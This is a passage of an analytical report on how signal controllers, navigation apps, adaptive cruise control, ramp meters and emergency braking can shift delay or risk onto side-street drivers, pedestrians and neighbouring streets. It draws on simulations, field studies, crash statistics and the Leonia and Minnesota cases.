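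The controller therefore scores better by holding the side-street driver for up to 17 minutes. If the rush hour ends in ten minutes, it scores best by holding the car until then. With only 30 cars a minute on the main road, the same interruption adds about 110 vehicle-seconds of delay, so holding the car improves the score only if a gap is due within two minutes. Side-street drivers are most at risk of long waits when the main road is nearly full.

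Missing data can also leave a queue waiting. *Transit-MP* (2025) describes max-pressure controllers that rely on position reports from connected vehicles. If nobody in a queue has a connected vehicle, the controller computes no pressure there and may never give it a green. The paper proposes a modified formula and proves that it prevents any queue from waiting forever, though the wait could still be very long.

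The best recent evidence on side streets comes from *FairSCOSCA* (Riehl, Weiss and colleagues, 2026), a simulation of conventional control at five signalled junctions on a main road in Esslingen, Germany, with traffic calibrated to a real weekday afternoon. The code of the conventional systems SCOOT and SCATS is a trade secret, so the researchers built an imitation from published descriptions. They tested two remedies. One limits how much a busy phase's green can grow when drivers on other approaches have accumulated long waits. The other ends a green early when a vehicle arrives at a red light that still has long to run, then gives the lost time back in the next cycle.

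| Controller | Average delay (s) | Longest delay (s) | Median delay, main road (s) | Median delay, side roads (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed timings | 325 | 2,677 | 318 | 338 |
| Max-pressure | 145 | 1,247 | 133 | 164 |
| SCOOT/SCATS imitation | 127 | 878 | 115 | 138 |
| With waiting-time penalty | 114 | 852 | 98 | 129 |
| With early end of green | 129 | 808 | 115 | 140 |

Drivers from side roads waited longer under all five controllers, and max-pressure was clearly worse for them than the SCOOT/SCATS imitation. Riehl and colleagues attribute this difference to the imitation's use of degree of saturation, the proportion of green time that traffic uses. Traffic tends to use a smaller share of the green time in a phase that already has plenty, so the formula stops adding more.

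With the waiting-time penalty, average delay fell by 13 seconds and more vehicles got through. The penalty's effect on fairness is less clear. Side-road drivers saved 9 seconds, but main-road drivers saved 17, so the gap between them widened from 22 to 31 seconds.

The evidence on the longest delay is weak for both remedies. With the penalty, the longest delay fell by only 26 seconds, much less than the roughly 300 seconds by which it typically varied between runs. For ending the green early, the paper's tables are inconsistent. In a second table, which separates drivers by where they started, the longest delay rises from about 660 seconds to over 1,020.

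### Making long waits count for more

The most direct remedy in a learned controller is to change how its objective adds up waits. If it sums the squares of the waits, one wait of 600 seconds adds 360,000 points to the penalty, while sixty waits of 10 seconds add 6,000.

One common reward has a similar effect, although its formula contains no square. In *Quantifying the Impact of Non-Stationarity in Reinforcement Learning-Based Traffic Signal Control* (2020), the reward is the fall in cumulative waiting time between decisions:

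*r*ₜ = *W*ₜ − *W*ₜ₊₁

Here *W*ₜ adds up the waits so far of all vehicles still on the approaches. A car that waits 600 seconds costs the controller a point every second, but the controller gets all 600 points back when the car drives off. If training valued all rewards equally, the wait would cost nothing overall. Training usually multiplies each later reward by another factor of γ, a number slightly below 1, and the total then works out as

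*W*₀ − (1 − γ) × (*W*₁ + γ*W*₂ + γ²*W*₃ + …)

The controller therefore does best by keeping *W* low at every moment. A car adds more to *W* the longer it has waited, and over a wait of *w* seconds it adds a total of about *w*²/2, ignoring the discount. The single 600-second wait now adds sixty times as much as the sixty short waits together.

How the reward is written also affects how well training works. In the simulation in *Momentum Based Reward Design for Low Emission Traffic Signal Control* (2026), the mean wait was 320 seconds with a reward based on waiting time and 4.4 seconds with a reward based on the change in waiting time. If the first reward was simply minus *W*, both should favour the same policies under the formula above, so the longer wait was probably due to poor training rather than a different objective.

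Other researchers add an explicit fairness term to the reward. The reward in *DeCoR* (2026) combines the worst individual delay with the number of people or vehicles waiting, and penalises extreme delays exponentially. *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Large-Scale Mixed Traffic Control* (2025) compares controllers with and without a fairness term, though in a simulation where robot vehicles decide whether to enter a junction that has no signals. An earlier learned controller without the term kept traffic on some approaches waiting for 270 to 437 seconds, depending on the share of robot vehicles. The new controller's fairness term greatly reduced these waits without making traffic less efficient overall.

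A cap on green time is simpler and doesn't depend on training. Without one, learned controllers can hold a green for a long time. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Adaptive Traffic Signal Control* (2019), the recommended limit was 50 seconds beyond the minimum green, and the controller exceeded it by up to 60 seconds in heavy simulated traffic.

A moderate cap seems to do little harm. *Decentralized Deep Reinforcement Learning for Network Level Traffic Signal Control* (2020) tested a controller that had trained with a 60-second cap. It performed about as well with a 50-second cap, but its results worsened quickly at 40 and 30 seconds. Caps of 50 and 40 seconds improved max-pressure control because they forced it to stop serving a continuously busy movement, but it performed poorly at 30 seconds.

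A maximum green time limits how long one phase can run, but not how long the other phases wait. A controller that can choose any phase next could alternate between two busy phases forever, staying within the maximum each time, and never serve a third. Preventing this takes either a separate limit on waiting time or a fixed order of phases.

### Greens in an unexpected order

Signals traditionally give green to each movement in the same order, and regular users learn it. A driver who sees the cross street's light turn yellow may expect to go next and start rolling forward. If the controller gives the green to someone else, that driver is moving at the wrong time. *Diagnosing Reinforcement Learning for Traffic Signal Control* (2019) says a fixed order is common practice partly because it matches drivers' expectations and can avoid safety problems.

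In their paper on phase re-service, Zhang and colleagues name starvation and safety as known problems for learned controllers that don't follow a fixed order of greens. Their policy keeps the order and chooses only how long each green lasts. The one exception is phase re-service, which gives the same movement a second green within a cycle. Engineers already use this at many junctions for busy left turns (which cross oncoming traffic in the United States). The second green typically follows the green for through traffic from the same direction, so it comes at a predictable point.

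A written rule forecasts the left-turn queue from the rate at which cars are arriving and inserts a second green if the forecast exceeds 200 metres.

The tests covered two simulated junctions with five traffic patterns each, and every combination was run 20 times. Average vehicle delay under the learned controller with re-service ranged from 1% higher to 30% lower than under the same kind of controller without it.

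The averages hide a large shift in waiting time between drivers. In one of the busier traffic patterns at a motorway ramp, left-turning drivers waited 174.5 seconds on average without re-service, while those going straight on in one direction waited 19. With re-service, the left-turn wait fell to 72 seconds. Waits rose by 6 and 14 seconds for two of the other three movements and fell by about 4 for the third. The left-turn wait of nearly three minutes without re-service shows that serving movements in a fixed order doesn't guarantee fairness, though the left turn's limited capacity may have contributed as much to that wait as the queue-length reward.

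In that test, the left turn got its second green in 45% of cycles, so a driver couldn't be sure what would come next, even though the rule always applies at the same point in the signal order. An unexpected green is plausibly dangerous, but the experiment didn't measure that danger. It measured delays, stops and throughput, and simulated drivers can't be surprised.

### People who don't count

If *Q*(*t*) includes only vehicles, thirty people waiting at the kerb add nothing to it, so letting them cross does not improve the controller's objective. A push button only partly solves this because it registers that somebody is waiting, but not how many people there are.

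Research on learned signal control usually leaves pedestrians out of the reward. In *Human-Centric Traffic Signal Control for Equity*, Zhang, Nassir and colleagues (2026) reviewed 44 papers on learned control of several junctions and found only two that included them.

Mobility Lab's *In Pittsburgh, machine learning improves traffic for all road users* (2018) reports that early in Surtrac's deployment, pedestrians said they were stranded at signals optimised for cars. The article gives no figures for the complaints or waiting times, but one would expect such complaints about a scheduler that minimises vehicle delay. Carnegie Mellon University's *Surtrac 2.0* describes an upgrade that coordinates the system with the walk signals to give pedestrians much more time to cross. The extra time helps slower walkers but doesn't necessarily shorten the wait for a walk signal.

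Including pedestrians in the reward works well in simulation. In *Towards Real-World Deployment of Reinforcement Learning for Traffic Signal Control* (2021), a controller trained to reduce both pedestrian and vehicle waits cut the average pedestrian wait by 76% compared with a simple rule that considered only vehicles. The average vehicle wait also fell, from 63 to 38 seconds. *Joint Pedestrian and Vehicle Traffic Optimization in Urban Environments using Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports an average pedestrian wait of 2.1 seconds at ordinary demand, compared with 5.9 seconds under fixed signals, and vehicle waits up to 52% shorter.

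Both papers compare a learned controller with a much simpler one that wasted everyone's time, so pedestrians could gain at nobody's expense. Once a controller has removed that waste, it can shorten some people's waits only by lengthening other people's.

Engineers can make that choice in advance by guaranteeing a pedestrian phase. Among the max-pressure variants that Al Asif and colleagues review, one that guarantees service to pedestrians reduces their delay but increases vehicle delay. The increase depends heavily on traffic. On the hypothetical main road above, stopping traffic for 25 seconds would add about 310 vehicle-seconds of delay with 30 cars arriving a minute, but about 2,800 with 54. The guarantee therefore adds the most vehicle delay in the rush hour, which is also when an optimiser without it would reduce vehicle delay most by skipping pedestrians.

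### Counting people instead of vehicles

Detectors register buses, but bus passengers are still at a disadvantage because an objective based on vehicles counts each bus as one vehicle, however many people are on board.

Suppose a controller must either delay a bus carrying 40 people for 10 seconds or delay 20 cars, each with only a driver, for 15 seconds. Delaying the bus adds 10 vehicle-seconds of delay and delaying the cars adds 300, so a controller that counts vehicles delays the bus. A controller that counts people delays the cars instead, because holding the bus would add 400 person-seconds and holding the cars adds only 300. The two totals are equal when the bus carries 30 people, so the controller needs a reasonable estimate of how full the bus is.

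The reward that Zhang, Nassir and colleagues designed counts people:

*r*ₜ = −(*w*ᵥ × people in delayed vehicles + *w*ₚ × waiting pedestrians)

Both weights are set to 1. A vehicle counts as delayed only when it is moving slower than 5 km/h, so people in a vehicle moving at 6 km/h are not counted as delayed.

They trained the controller on a simulated road corridor in Melbourne and compared it with nine others, running each test 20 times. The table shows the average delay per vehicle and the average wait per pedestrian, in seconds, for four of the ten controllers. CMRM is another learned controller, and a green wave times successive signals so that traffic can pass without stopping.

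| Controller | Vehicles, off-peak | Pedestrians, off-peak | Vehicles, rush hour | Pedestrians, rush hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed timings | 166 | 317 | 311 | 304 |
| Fixed timings with green wave | 140 | 316 | 258 | 309 |
| CMRM | 156 | 46 | 238 | 57 |
| Person-based reward | 98 | 77 | 134 | 72 |

The fixed timings were probably a weak baseline, because pedestrians waited over five minutes under them, which is several cycles at most real junctions. The comparison with CMRM is more informative. Off-peak, pedestrians waited 31 seconds longer under the person-based controller than under CMRM, while vehicles were delayed 58 seconds less. Zhang and colleagues in Melbourne suggest that their controller favoured vehicles because far more people were travelling in them.

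Counting everyone equally therefore protects a full bus but not necessarily a lone pedestrian, because the objective is still a total and one person's wait can be outweighed by the traffic on a busy road, as the side-street driver's was. A city that wants shorter waits for people on foot could set *w*ₚ above 1, but that would be a policy decision about whose time matters more. The comparison can't isolate the effect of person weights, because the controllers differ in design as well as in reward.

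### Field results from named systems

Published results from the street mostly concern vehicles, and most come from the developers.

Surtrac's first pilot covered nine junctions in Pittsburgh in 2012. A Mobility Lab article repeats the developers' figures for the system: 25% less travel time, over 40% less waiting at junctions, 30% fewer stops and 20% lower emissions. It also includes complaints from pedestrians. Both can be accurate, because the average car journey can get shorter while pedestrians wait longer to cross.

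Google's Green Light models traffic using driving trends from Google Maps, but it only recommends changes to existing signal plans, which city engineers can accept or reject. According to Google's *Our project to reduce traffic emissions with AI has expanded* (2025), it covered 114 junctions in Boston and was live in 18 cities. The company claims that it could cut stops by up to 30% and emissions by up to 10%. The stops figure comes from Google's own early before-and-after analysis of tests in 2022 and 2023, and the emissions figure is modelled, according to footnotes in Google's *Project Green Light’s work to reduce urban emissions using AI*. Both figures describe the best case rather than the typical junction. Data from drivers' phones may be very good for finding where cars stop, but it doesn't measure how long people wait to cross the road.

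VivaCity, whose learned policy ran real junctions in Greater Manchester, claims in Future Transport News' *Vivacity's Smart Junctions Journey for Traffic Signals* that its trials cut journey times through a junction by 23% on average. The rough tie with MOVA in Cambridge is also the company's own finding, reported by its chief executive in a quote published by Connecting Cambridgeshire. The MOVA system had been recalibrated, which makes the comparison stricter, because a new system can easily look good beside an old one that nobody has adjusted for years. The chief executive also said that better detection made it possible to prioritise people walking and cycling, but that does not show that they waited less.

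### Crashes before and after

Adaptive signals could make a junction safer or more dangerous. Fewer stops on the main road should reduce rear-end crashes, but Riehl and colleagues argue that people who find a wait unreasonably long are more likely to ignore a red light.

Researchers usually measure the net effect with a crash modification factor, the number of crashes after a change divided by the number expected without it. A factor of 0.9 means 10% fewer crashes. Authorities often make changes at junctions that have just had a few unusually bad years and would probably have improved anyway. The empirical Bayes method corrects for this by combining each junction's crash record with the average for similar junctions. None of the following studies tests a policy trained by reinforcement learning.

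Ma et al. (2015), in *Estimation of the Safety Effects of an Adaptive Traffic Signal Control System*, studied 47 junctions in Virginia and estimated a crash modification factor of 0.83 (standard error 0.05), or 17% fewer crashes overall. Fatal and injury crashes showed no statistically significant change. The study used five years of data per junction from before installation but only about 17 months from afterwards, which is a short period for judging rare, severe crashes. CMF Clearinghouse's *Install adaptive traffic signal control*, an entry in a federal database, lists a similar factor of 0.87 from a 2018 study.

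A larger evaluation for the Federal Highway Administration, *Developing Crash Modification Factors for Adaptive Signal Control Technologies* (Avelar, Park and colleagues, 2021), found different results across urban corridors in three states. In Virginia, total crashes fell by 13%, though this was significant only at the looser 10% level. Fatal and severe crashes fell by 36%, and angle crashes, in which vehicles typically collide while crossing paths, fell by 40%. In Florida and Texas, the evaluation found no statistical evidence of a change in safety except for a 44% fall in rear-end crashes.

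Tang et al. (2020) report the least favourable result in *Crash Modification Factors for Adaptive Traffic Signal Control*. On the corridors they examined, total and angle crashes rose slightly, while rear-end crashes and crashes with deaths or injuries fell, but none of these changes was statistically significant. They describe earlier findings as mixed and criticise many of the earlier studies for small samples or weak designs.

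A road authority can have good reason to install adaptive signals even if they don't prevent any crashes. Avelar and colleagues estimated benefits of about 66 times the cost if other places matched Virginia's safety gains, and 25 times the cost from smoother traffic alone. The estimate for smoother traffic depends on whose time is counted, and measuring only vehicle delay leaves out the people waiting to cross.

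## When does a local improvement move the harm elsewhere?

A controller can improve everything it measures while conditions get worse on a street, at an hour or for a group of people that it doesn't measure. Pan and colleagues call this fault "wrong scope". They demonstrated it in a small simulation, but navigation apps, adaptive cruise control and freeway ramp signals can have similar effects on real roads. These systems mainly use conventional methods, so displaced harm doesn't require machine learning.

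### How a shortcut can slow everyone down

A navigation app looks for the quickest route for one driver at a time. The search itself is conventional, although an app may use a learned module to predict how long each road will take. (Strictly, an app isn't control software, because the driver can ignore it. But if enough drivers follow its advice, it changes traffic much as a signal does.)

In 1968, the German mathematician Dietrich Braess showed that adding a road to a network can lengthen every driver's trip. In the usual example, 4,000 drivers travel from Start to End, each choosing to go through town A or town B. The route through A begins with a narrow road, which takes *T*/100 minutes when *T* cars use it, and continues on a wide road that always takes 45 minutes. The route through B has the same two kinds of road in reverse order.

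Drivers split evenly between the routes, because if one were quicker, some would switch to it. With 2,000 cars on each, every journey takes 2,000/100 + 45 = 65 minutes.

Now suppose a link road opens from A to B and takes almost no time to drive. The first driver to try it can use both narrow roads and arrive in about 20 + 20 = 40 minutes, saving 25. Other drivers follow, and each adds traffic to a narrow road that others are using. Once all 4,000 have switched, the journey takes 40 + 40 = 80 minutes, 15 minutes longer than before the link opened. Nobody switches back, because an old route would now take 40 + 45 = 85 minutes.

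Easley and Kleinberg (2012), in *Modeling Network Traffic Using Game Theory*, treat this kind of choice as a game because each driver's best route depends on the congestion others cause. The 80-minute outcome is a Nash equilibrium, meaning no driver can gain by changing only their own route. An app that always recommends the quickest route pushes traffic towards such an equilibrium. It can also show thousands of strangers a back street that only local people used to know, which gives them a new route without a new link road.

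The link does harm because too many drivers take it. Total travel time is lowest when 500 drivers use it and the other 3,500 split evenly between the old routes, which puts 2,250 cars on each narrow road. The 500 then arrive in 45 minutes and everyone else in 67.5, for an average of 64.7, slightly better than without the link.

*The Price of Anarchy in Transportation Networks* (2016) proposes having navigation apps recommend the routes that are best for drivers as a group. The "price of anarchy" is the total travel time when drivers choose for themselves, divided by the lowest possible total. In this example it is 80/64.7, or about 1.24.

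The app would use the same search but add to each road's travel time the delay that one more car causes everyone else. On a narrow road, a driver spends *T*/100 minutes and adds 1/100 of a minute to each of the other *T* journeys, so the total is 2*T*/100 minutes. With 2,250 cars on each narrow road, all three routes have the same total, 90 minutes, and the traffic settles at the best split.

One problem is that 3,500 people would be following directions 22.5 minutes slower than the shortcut, which they could find on a rival app. The paper also suggests automated vehicles that cooperate on routes without asking the driver, which would avoid this problem but take away the driver's choice.

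### Did apps fill the streets of Leonia?

*Integration of Information Patterns in the Modeling and Design of Mobility Management* (2017) models what happens as more drivers use routing apps. With no app users, roughly the situation in 2005, most traffic stays on the slow freeway while the arterial roads beside it move quickly. As app use grows, more drivers leave the freeway for these roads, which handle traffic less efficiently because of their lights and stop signs. According to the paper, this sometimes relieves the freeway. These results come from a model, however, and establishing how much of the traffic on a particular street an app has caused is much harder.

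Leonia, New Jersey, is a small borough about a mile west of the George Washington Bridge. In January 2018 it closed 60 streets to non-residents during the daily rush hours, 6 to 10 a.m. and 4 to 9 p.m., according to Olohan in *Leonia road closures called ‘legally invalid’*. Officials blamed drivers following apps such as Waze and Google Maps. In The Press Group's *Controversial move to ban bridge traffic draws rebuke*, the mayor said that 4,000 vehicles a day used one local road, and 12,000 when the bridge was jammed.

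The police chief complained that the apps needed to get better at judging whether a road was suitable for through traffic. He also praised Waze for updating its map to show the closures (The Christian Science Monitor, *New Jersey town closes streets to reduce traffic congestion due to apps*).

Apps were probably not the whole explanation. According to WNYC's *New Jersey Suburb Closes Roads to Out-of-Towners* (2018), Leonia had been a popular detour for decades. When the borough later sought state approval for revised closures, it relied on a traffic report from 1998, long before smartphone navigation. The state did its own traffic counts and did not attribute the rush-hour traffic to drivers leaving the highways and cutting through local streets to the bridge.

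The state transport commissioner rejected Leonia's revised closures partly because of those counts, and the Appellate Division of the Superior Court of New Jersey upheld her decision in *In re Borough of Leonia Ordinance Numbers 2018-14, 2018-15, and 2018-17* (2022). Neither decision is an independent finding about the apps, because the transport department had been Leonia's opponent in court and judges in such appeals defer to an agency's expertise. Leonia also argued that three years of traffic counts supported its own case.

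The closures may have moved the harm again. Officials and residents in neighbouring Englewood objected to them, and one resident called the situation unfair. Leonia was using a conventional rule, with signs and a $200 penalty, but its objective too was to improve its own streets and did not include its neighbours'.

A judge had already struck down the first version of the closures because they affected a state road without state approval. CBS News reported that the borough also had to notify Waze and other apps. The judge refused to reconsider in *Rosa v. Borough of Leonia* (Bariso, 2018). He wrote that residents only had to leave for work or school a few minutes earlier, and that the many drivers passing through would suffer more from the closures than the town would from reopening its streets.

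Route guidance shortens many trips and is especially useful when an accident blocks the main road. If the 8,000 extra vehicles on a bad day in Leonia each saved five minutes (an invented figure), their drivers would save about 670 hours in total, which might well be more than the time residents lose. But adding up travel times leaves out noise and the difficulty of crossing a street that suddenly has three times its normal traffic.

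### The twentieth car

Adaptive cruise control holds a set speed and slows the car when it gets too close to the vehicle ahead. A simple conventional version uses the formula

acceleration = *k*₁(*s* − *τv*) + *k*₂(*u* − *v*)

where *s* is the gap to the car ahead beyond the minimum gap at a standstill, *v* is the car's own speed and *u* is the speed of the car ahead. The following time *τ* is the number of seconds the car should stay behind. The two constants determine how strongly it responds to a wrong gap and to a difference in speed.

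Each car can follow this formula safely and still cause trouble for the traffic behind. If each car brakes slightly harder than the one ahead, a small dip in speed grows as it travels back along the line. Engineers call this string instability. With growth of 10% per car, a dip of 1 km/h becomes 1.1²⁰, or about 6.7 km/h, after twenty cars. In a line travelling at 100 km/h, traffic would stop about 49 cars back, and the drivers there would see no cause for the jam.

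For the formula above, the line is stable against every small disturbance only if

*k*₁*τ*² + 2*k*₂*τ* ≥ 2

With *k*₁ = 0.1, *k*₂ = 0.3 and a following time of 1.5 seconds (invented but plausible values), the left side is only about 1.1. Waves with more than about 21 seconds between dips then grow by up to 8% per car, while those with shorter intervals fade. A following time of 2.4 seconds would make the line stable, but fewer cars would fit on the road because of the longer gaps.

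In *Model based string stability of adaptive cruise control systems using field data*, Gunter, Janssen and colleagues (2019) tested a 2015 luxury electric car with commercial adaptive cruise control. They fitted a car-following model to measurements of the car's speed, its gap to the car ahead and the two cars' relative speed. At both the shortest and longest following settings, the best-fitting models were string unstable, meaning that some disturbances grow as they pass back through a line of cars. A moderately long line of such cars could still damp other disturbances.

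The result comes from one older model of car, and the researchers calculated how a long line of these cars would behave rather than driving one. They also fitted their model to the car's observed behaviour, so the test can't show whether the manufacturer's software contained a learned module, and a fixed formula is enough to produce the instability.

Human drivers also cause phantom jams, so string instability doesn't prove that cruise control makes traffic worse overall. *Are commercially implemented adaptive cruise control systems string stable?* (2019) describes experiments in which cars that communicated with one another achieved string stability, even with human drivers among them, but cars on sale at the time lacked this connection. Developers have also trained controllers to smooth out traffic waves.

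### Minnesota switches off its ramp meters

A ramp meter is a signal that lets vehicles onto a freeway a few at a time. It breaks up groups of cars so that they can merge more easily, and it keeps the freeway moving by making people wait on the ramp. The meters around Minneapolis and St Paul, which used conventional control, underwent an unusually direct test in 2000.

Many drivers disliked waiting at the ramp meters. According to Streets.mn's *Ramp Meter at I-35W* (2014), the state transport department tried to avoid a shutdown by commissioning three university studies, none of which involved turning the meters off. In May 2000 the legislature insisted on a shutdown of at least four weeks. That autumn, the department switched off more than 430 meters (*Traffic Equilibration*, 2002) for eight weeks.

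Cambridge Systematics collected data for five weeks with the ramp meters on, then for five weeks with them off, starting on 16 October. The table shows rush-hour averages from the firm's *Twin Cities Ramp Meter Evaluation* for the corridors it studied. The crash counts cover all metered freeways.

| Measure | Meters on | Meters off |
|---|---|---|
| Freeway travel time over about nine miles (minutes) | 10.8 | 13.2 |
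| Standard deviation of freeway travel time (minutes) | 2.1 | 4.0 |
| Time on the ramp (minutes) | 2.6 | 0.3 |
| Vehicles on the freeway per rush-hour period | 14,442 | 13,168 |
| Crashes | 261 | 476 |

Crashes rose by 82%, but they normally rise at that time of year as evenings get darker and the weather worsens. Based on 1998 and 1999, the evaluators expected 377 crashes without any change to the meters, so the excess was 99, or 26%. A rough calculation from the counts puts the standard error of this excess at about 40, so chance alone is unlikely to explain it, but the size of the effect is quite uncertain. After seasonal adjustment, sideswipes had tripled, which makes sense if cars were merging in groups. Injury crashes rose by only about 3%, and there were too few to draw a firm conclusion.

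In an average corridor, the ramp meters saved freeway traffic about 590 vehicle-hours per rush-hour period but added about 516 vehicle-hours of delay on the ramps. The net saving was about 74 vehicle-hours, an eighth of what an operator would have measured on the freeway alone.

Cambridge Systematics estimated an annual benefit of about $40 million for the whole region, of which shorter travel time accounted for only $247,000. More predictable journeys were worth $25.4 million and fewer crashes $18.2 million, while extra fuel consumption cost $8 million. Total travel time would therefore have been a poor measure of the meters' benefits, even if it had included time spent on the ramps. However, Cambridge Systematics extrapolated the annual figures from a few autumn weeks, and they depend heavily on the value it assigned to an hour of unexpected delay.

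### Who waited on the ramps?

The meters made some drivers wait while others got a faster freeway without waiting. Only 54% of rush-hour travellers in the corridors regularly met a working meter. The rest included people who joined the freeway outside the metered area and people who used the carpool bypass lanes.

Trip length also mattered. Based on the average figures, a driver who waited 2.3 minutes at a meter had to travel about eight and a half miles on the freeway to make up the time. That distance varied by road. On Route 169, according to *Ramp Meters on Trial*, trips of more than three exits were quicker with meters and shorter ones were slower. On northbound I-35W in the morning, the shutdown added less than a minute to the freeway journey but saved about three minutes on the ramp. Drivers there told the survey team that their trips had become shorter, while those on I-494 said theirs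 had become longer.

In *Estimation of Demand Response to Ramp Metering*, Zhang and Levinson found from freeway detector data that ramp meters encouraged people to put off short non-work trips until the meters were off. Someone who goes shopping later to avoid a ramp queue has changed their plans because of the meters but adds nothing to the measured delay. When the meters were on, queues also spilled back from some ramps into nearby junctions, where they could hold up people who weren't going to the freeway.

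When the state turned meters back on, it cut their hours and let cars through faster. The U.S. Department of Transportation reports that traffic flow and safety remained worse than before the shutdown, but that support for abolishing the meters fell from 21% of commuters in 2000 to about 14% in 2001, which it credits to the limits on waiting time. The state had given up some efficiency to distribute the waiting in a way more people could accept.

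In *Balancing Efficiency and Equity of Ramp Meters*, Zhang and Levinson argue that minimising total travel time gives the most efficient but least equitable result. They instead minimise a weighted total, which builds the trade-off between efficiency and equity into the objective. Under certain assumptions, this amounts to weighting ramp delay non-linearly, much like squaring the waits at a junction.

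### What a wider objective would need to measure

Each of these systems was built to serve particular people or roads. A navigation company serves its users, a car maker serves its customers, and a freeway operator looks after the freeway. The software can harm other people even when it works as its developers intended, so testing it against its specification won't detect the harm.

A wider objective for route guidance would need traffic counts from residential streets as well as journey times, and preferably some measure of noise and of how long people wait to cross. The counts would have to begin before the app's advice changed. Otherwise, no one could distinguish new app traffic from an old local habit of driving on those streets, which was part of the difficulty in Leonia.

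A cruise control test would need to compare the speed changes of the car ahead with those of the car under test, for slow disturbances as well as sudden ones. Checking that the car keeps a safe gap isn't enough. For ramp meters, the operator would need to know the wait on every ramp, the length of queues on nearby streets and the number of trips people postponed, all broken down by length of trip, because an average over all drivers would hide the effect on people who travel only two exits.

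Even with better measurement, the operator still has to decide how much one person's delay should count against another's saving. Switching a system off for a few weeks can reveal effects that nobody thought to include in the objective, but only if detectors are in the right places, and it can be hard to know in advance where those are. When Minnesota switched off its ramp meters, the average freeway corridor lost about 1,300 vehicles per rush-hour period, and the parallel roads in the study didn't gain them. The evaluators concluded that most had probably moved to other hours or to local streets that weren't being monitored.

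## What happens when a driver-assistance system misreads the road?

Driver assistance can hurt people even when its objective is good. Automatic emergency braking is meant to stop the car before it hits something, but the software has to work out from sensor data whether there is anything to hit. Sometimes it brakes hard when no hazard exists, which is called a false activation. At other times it misses a real hazard and fails to brake.

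### From an image to the brakes

Emergency braking systems usually use a neural network to draw boxes around the parts of each camera image that may contain a person or a vehicle. The network gives each box a confidence score, typically between 0 and 1, and the software discards boxes that score below a threshold. The software then usually tracks the remaining objects over several images, so that a box that appears only once doesn't trigger the brakes. The car brakes if a collision is close and the driver hasn't reacted.

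Recognising a hazard late can be nearly as bad as missing it. A car travelling at 40 km/h covers about 11 metres a second and needs roughly 8 metres to stop if it brakes hard on a dry road. If the software starts braking only 5 metres from a pedestrian, the car is still doing about 24 km/h when it hits them.

Lowering the confidence threshold for automatic braking makes the system brake for more real hazards, but also for more shadows and bridges. As an invented example, suppose cars encounter 10 real emergencies and a million harmless objects every million kilometres. With a low threshold, the system brakes in 9 of the emergencies and for 1 in 20,000 of the harmless objects, which makes 50 false activations. A higher threshold cuts the false activations to 10, but the system then brakes in only 7 of the emergencies. Even with these tiny error rates, false activations outnumber correct ones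 at both thresholds because harmless objects are so much more common than emergencies.

At a rate of ten false activations per million kilometres, someone who drives 15,000 km a year would experience one about every seven years. A million cars driven that much would produce 150,000 a year. Developers could easily miss the problem in road testing, since a 10,000 km test drive would have about a 90% chance of producing no false activations. To be 95% confident that the true rate was below ten per million kilometres, a developer would need about 300,000 km of driving without one.

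A false activation usually does much less harm than a missed emergency, so a developer shouldn't simply minimise the number of errors. Let *p* be the probability that an object is a real hazard, *M* the harm from failing to brake for a real hazard, and *F* the harm from braking for nothing. Braking does less harm on average when

*p* × *M* > (1 − *p*) × *F*, or equivalently *p* > *F* / (*F* + *M*)

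If a missed emergency is 99 times as harmful as a false activation, the car should brake whenever the probability of a real hazard is above 1%. But few drivers would tolerate a car that brakes when there is a 98% chance that nothing is there. Many would switch the system off, and then it couldn't prevent any crashes. This rule also works only if the probability is accurate, and a network's confidence score may not be an accurate probability. Objects that score 0.9 could turn out to be real hazards much less than 90% of the time.

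A second sensor can reduce false activations without a higher threshold. If the software brakes only when both the camera and the radar detect an obstacle, a shadow that the network mistakes for one won't trigger the brakes, because radar doesn't respond to shadows. However, the car also won't brake for any hazard that either sensor misses. If each sensor independently misses 5% of hazards, the pair misses nearly 10%.

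### Speed signs and drowsy drivers

The EU requires speed-limit recognition in new cars as part of speed assistance. A neural network finds and reads the signs, and a digital map often supplies the limit where the camera finds none. The system can give the wrong limit even when the network reads every sign correctly, because a sign may apply only to an exit lane, to lorries or to certain hours.

Measuring accuracy by the share of distance over which a car shows the correct speed limit can hide the errors that matter most. A car that shows the correct limit for 100 km of motorway and the wrong one for 300 metres past a school scores 99.7%. The consequences also depend on how the car uses the reading. A wrong limit on the dashboard is a nuisance, and may falsely reassure the driver if it is too high. If cruise control follows the reading, a falsely low limit on a motorway could slow the car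 abruptly in fast traffic.

Driver monitoring uses a camera pointed at the driver. A network estimates whether the driver's eyes are open and where they are looking, and the software gives a warning if they stay closed or turned away for too long. If the time limit is too short, drivers get warnings for checking a mirror and may learn to ignore them. With a two-second limit, a car at 110 km/h travels about 61 metres before the first warning. Failing to detect a sleeping driver can also make other errors worse, because the driver can't override a false activation.

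### Pedestrians in reflective clothing

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American motor insurers, tested whether clothing that makes people easier for drivers to see also helps emergency braking. In *A case study of nighttime pedestrian automatic emergency braking performance*, Kidd and Spivey (2025) describe driving three small SUVs from the 2023 model year at 40 km/h towards an adult mannequin on a crosswalk at night. The mannequin crossed from either the near or the far side of the road.

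The mannequin wore black clothing, white clothing, black trousers with a reflective running jacket, or black clothing with reflective strips on the limbs and joints. Kidd and Spivey tested each outfit with no street lighting, with 10 lux and with 20 lux, the level US federal guidance recommends for crosswalks. The cars used low beams, except in an extra test that used high beams with black clothing and no street lighting.

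The cars hit the mannequin in 59% of 167 trials. The Honda CR-V hit it in 84% of its trials and the Mazda CX-5 in 88%, while the Subaru Forester hit it only once. The table shows how much the Honda and the Mazda slowed with their low beams on, according to IIHS's *High-visibility clothing may thwart pedestrian crash prevention sensors* (2025). A 100% speed reduction means the car stopped in time.

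| Car and street lighting | Black clothing | Reflective jacket | Reflective strips | White clothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honda, none | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Honda, 10 lux | 9% | 0% | 0% | 95% |
| Honda, 20 lux | 39% | 0% | 0% | 62% |
| Mazda, none | 30% | 53% | 0% | 38% |
| Mazda, 10 lux | 31% | 58% | 0% | 33% |
| Mazda, 20 lux | 84% | 62% | 0% | 32% |

Neither car slowed for the reflective strips. Engineers place such strips on the joints because drivers quickly recognise the pattern of movement as a person walking. Kidd and Spivey suggest that the software may have registered the strips as separate pieces rather than as a whole person, but they couldn't check because they didn't have access to the software.

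With 20 lux of lighting, the Honda slowed by 39% for the mannequin in plain black but did not slow at all when the mannequin wore a reflective jacket. The jacket helped with the Mazda in two of the three lighting conditions, so no simple rule about bright clothing fits both cars.

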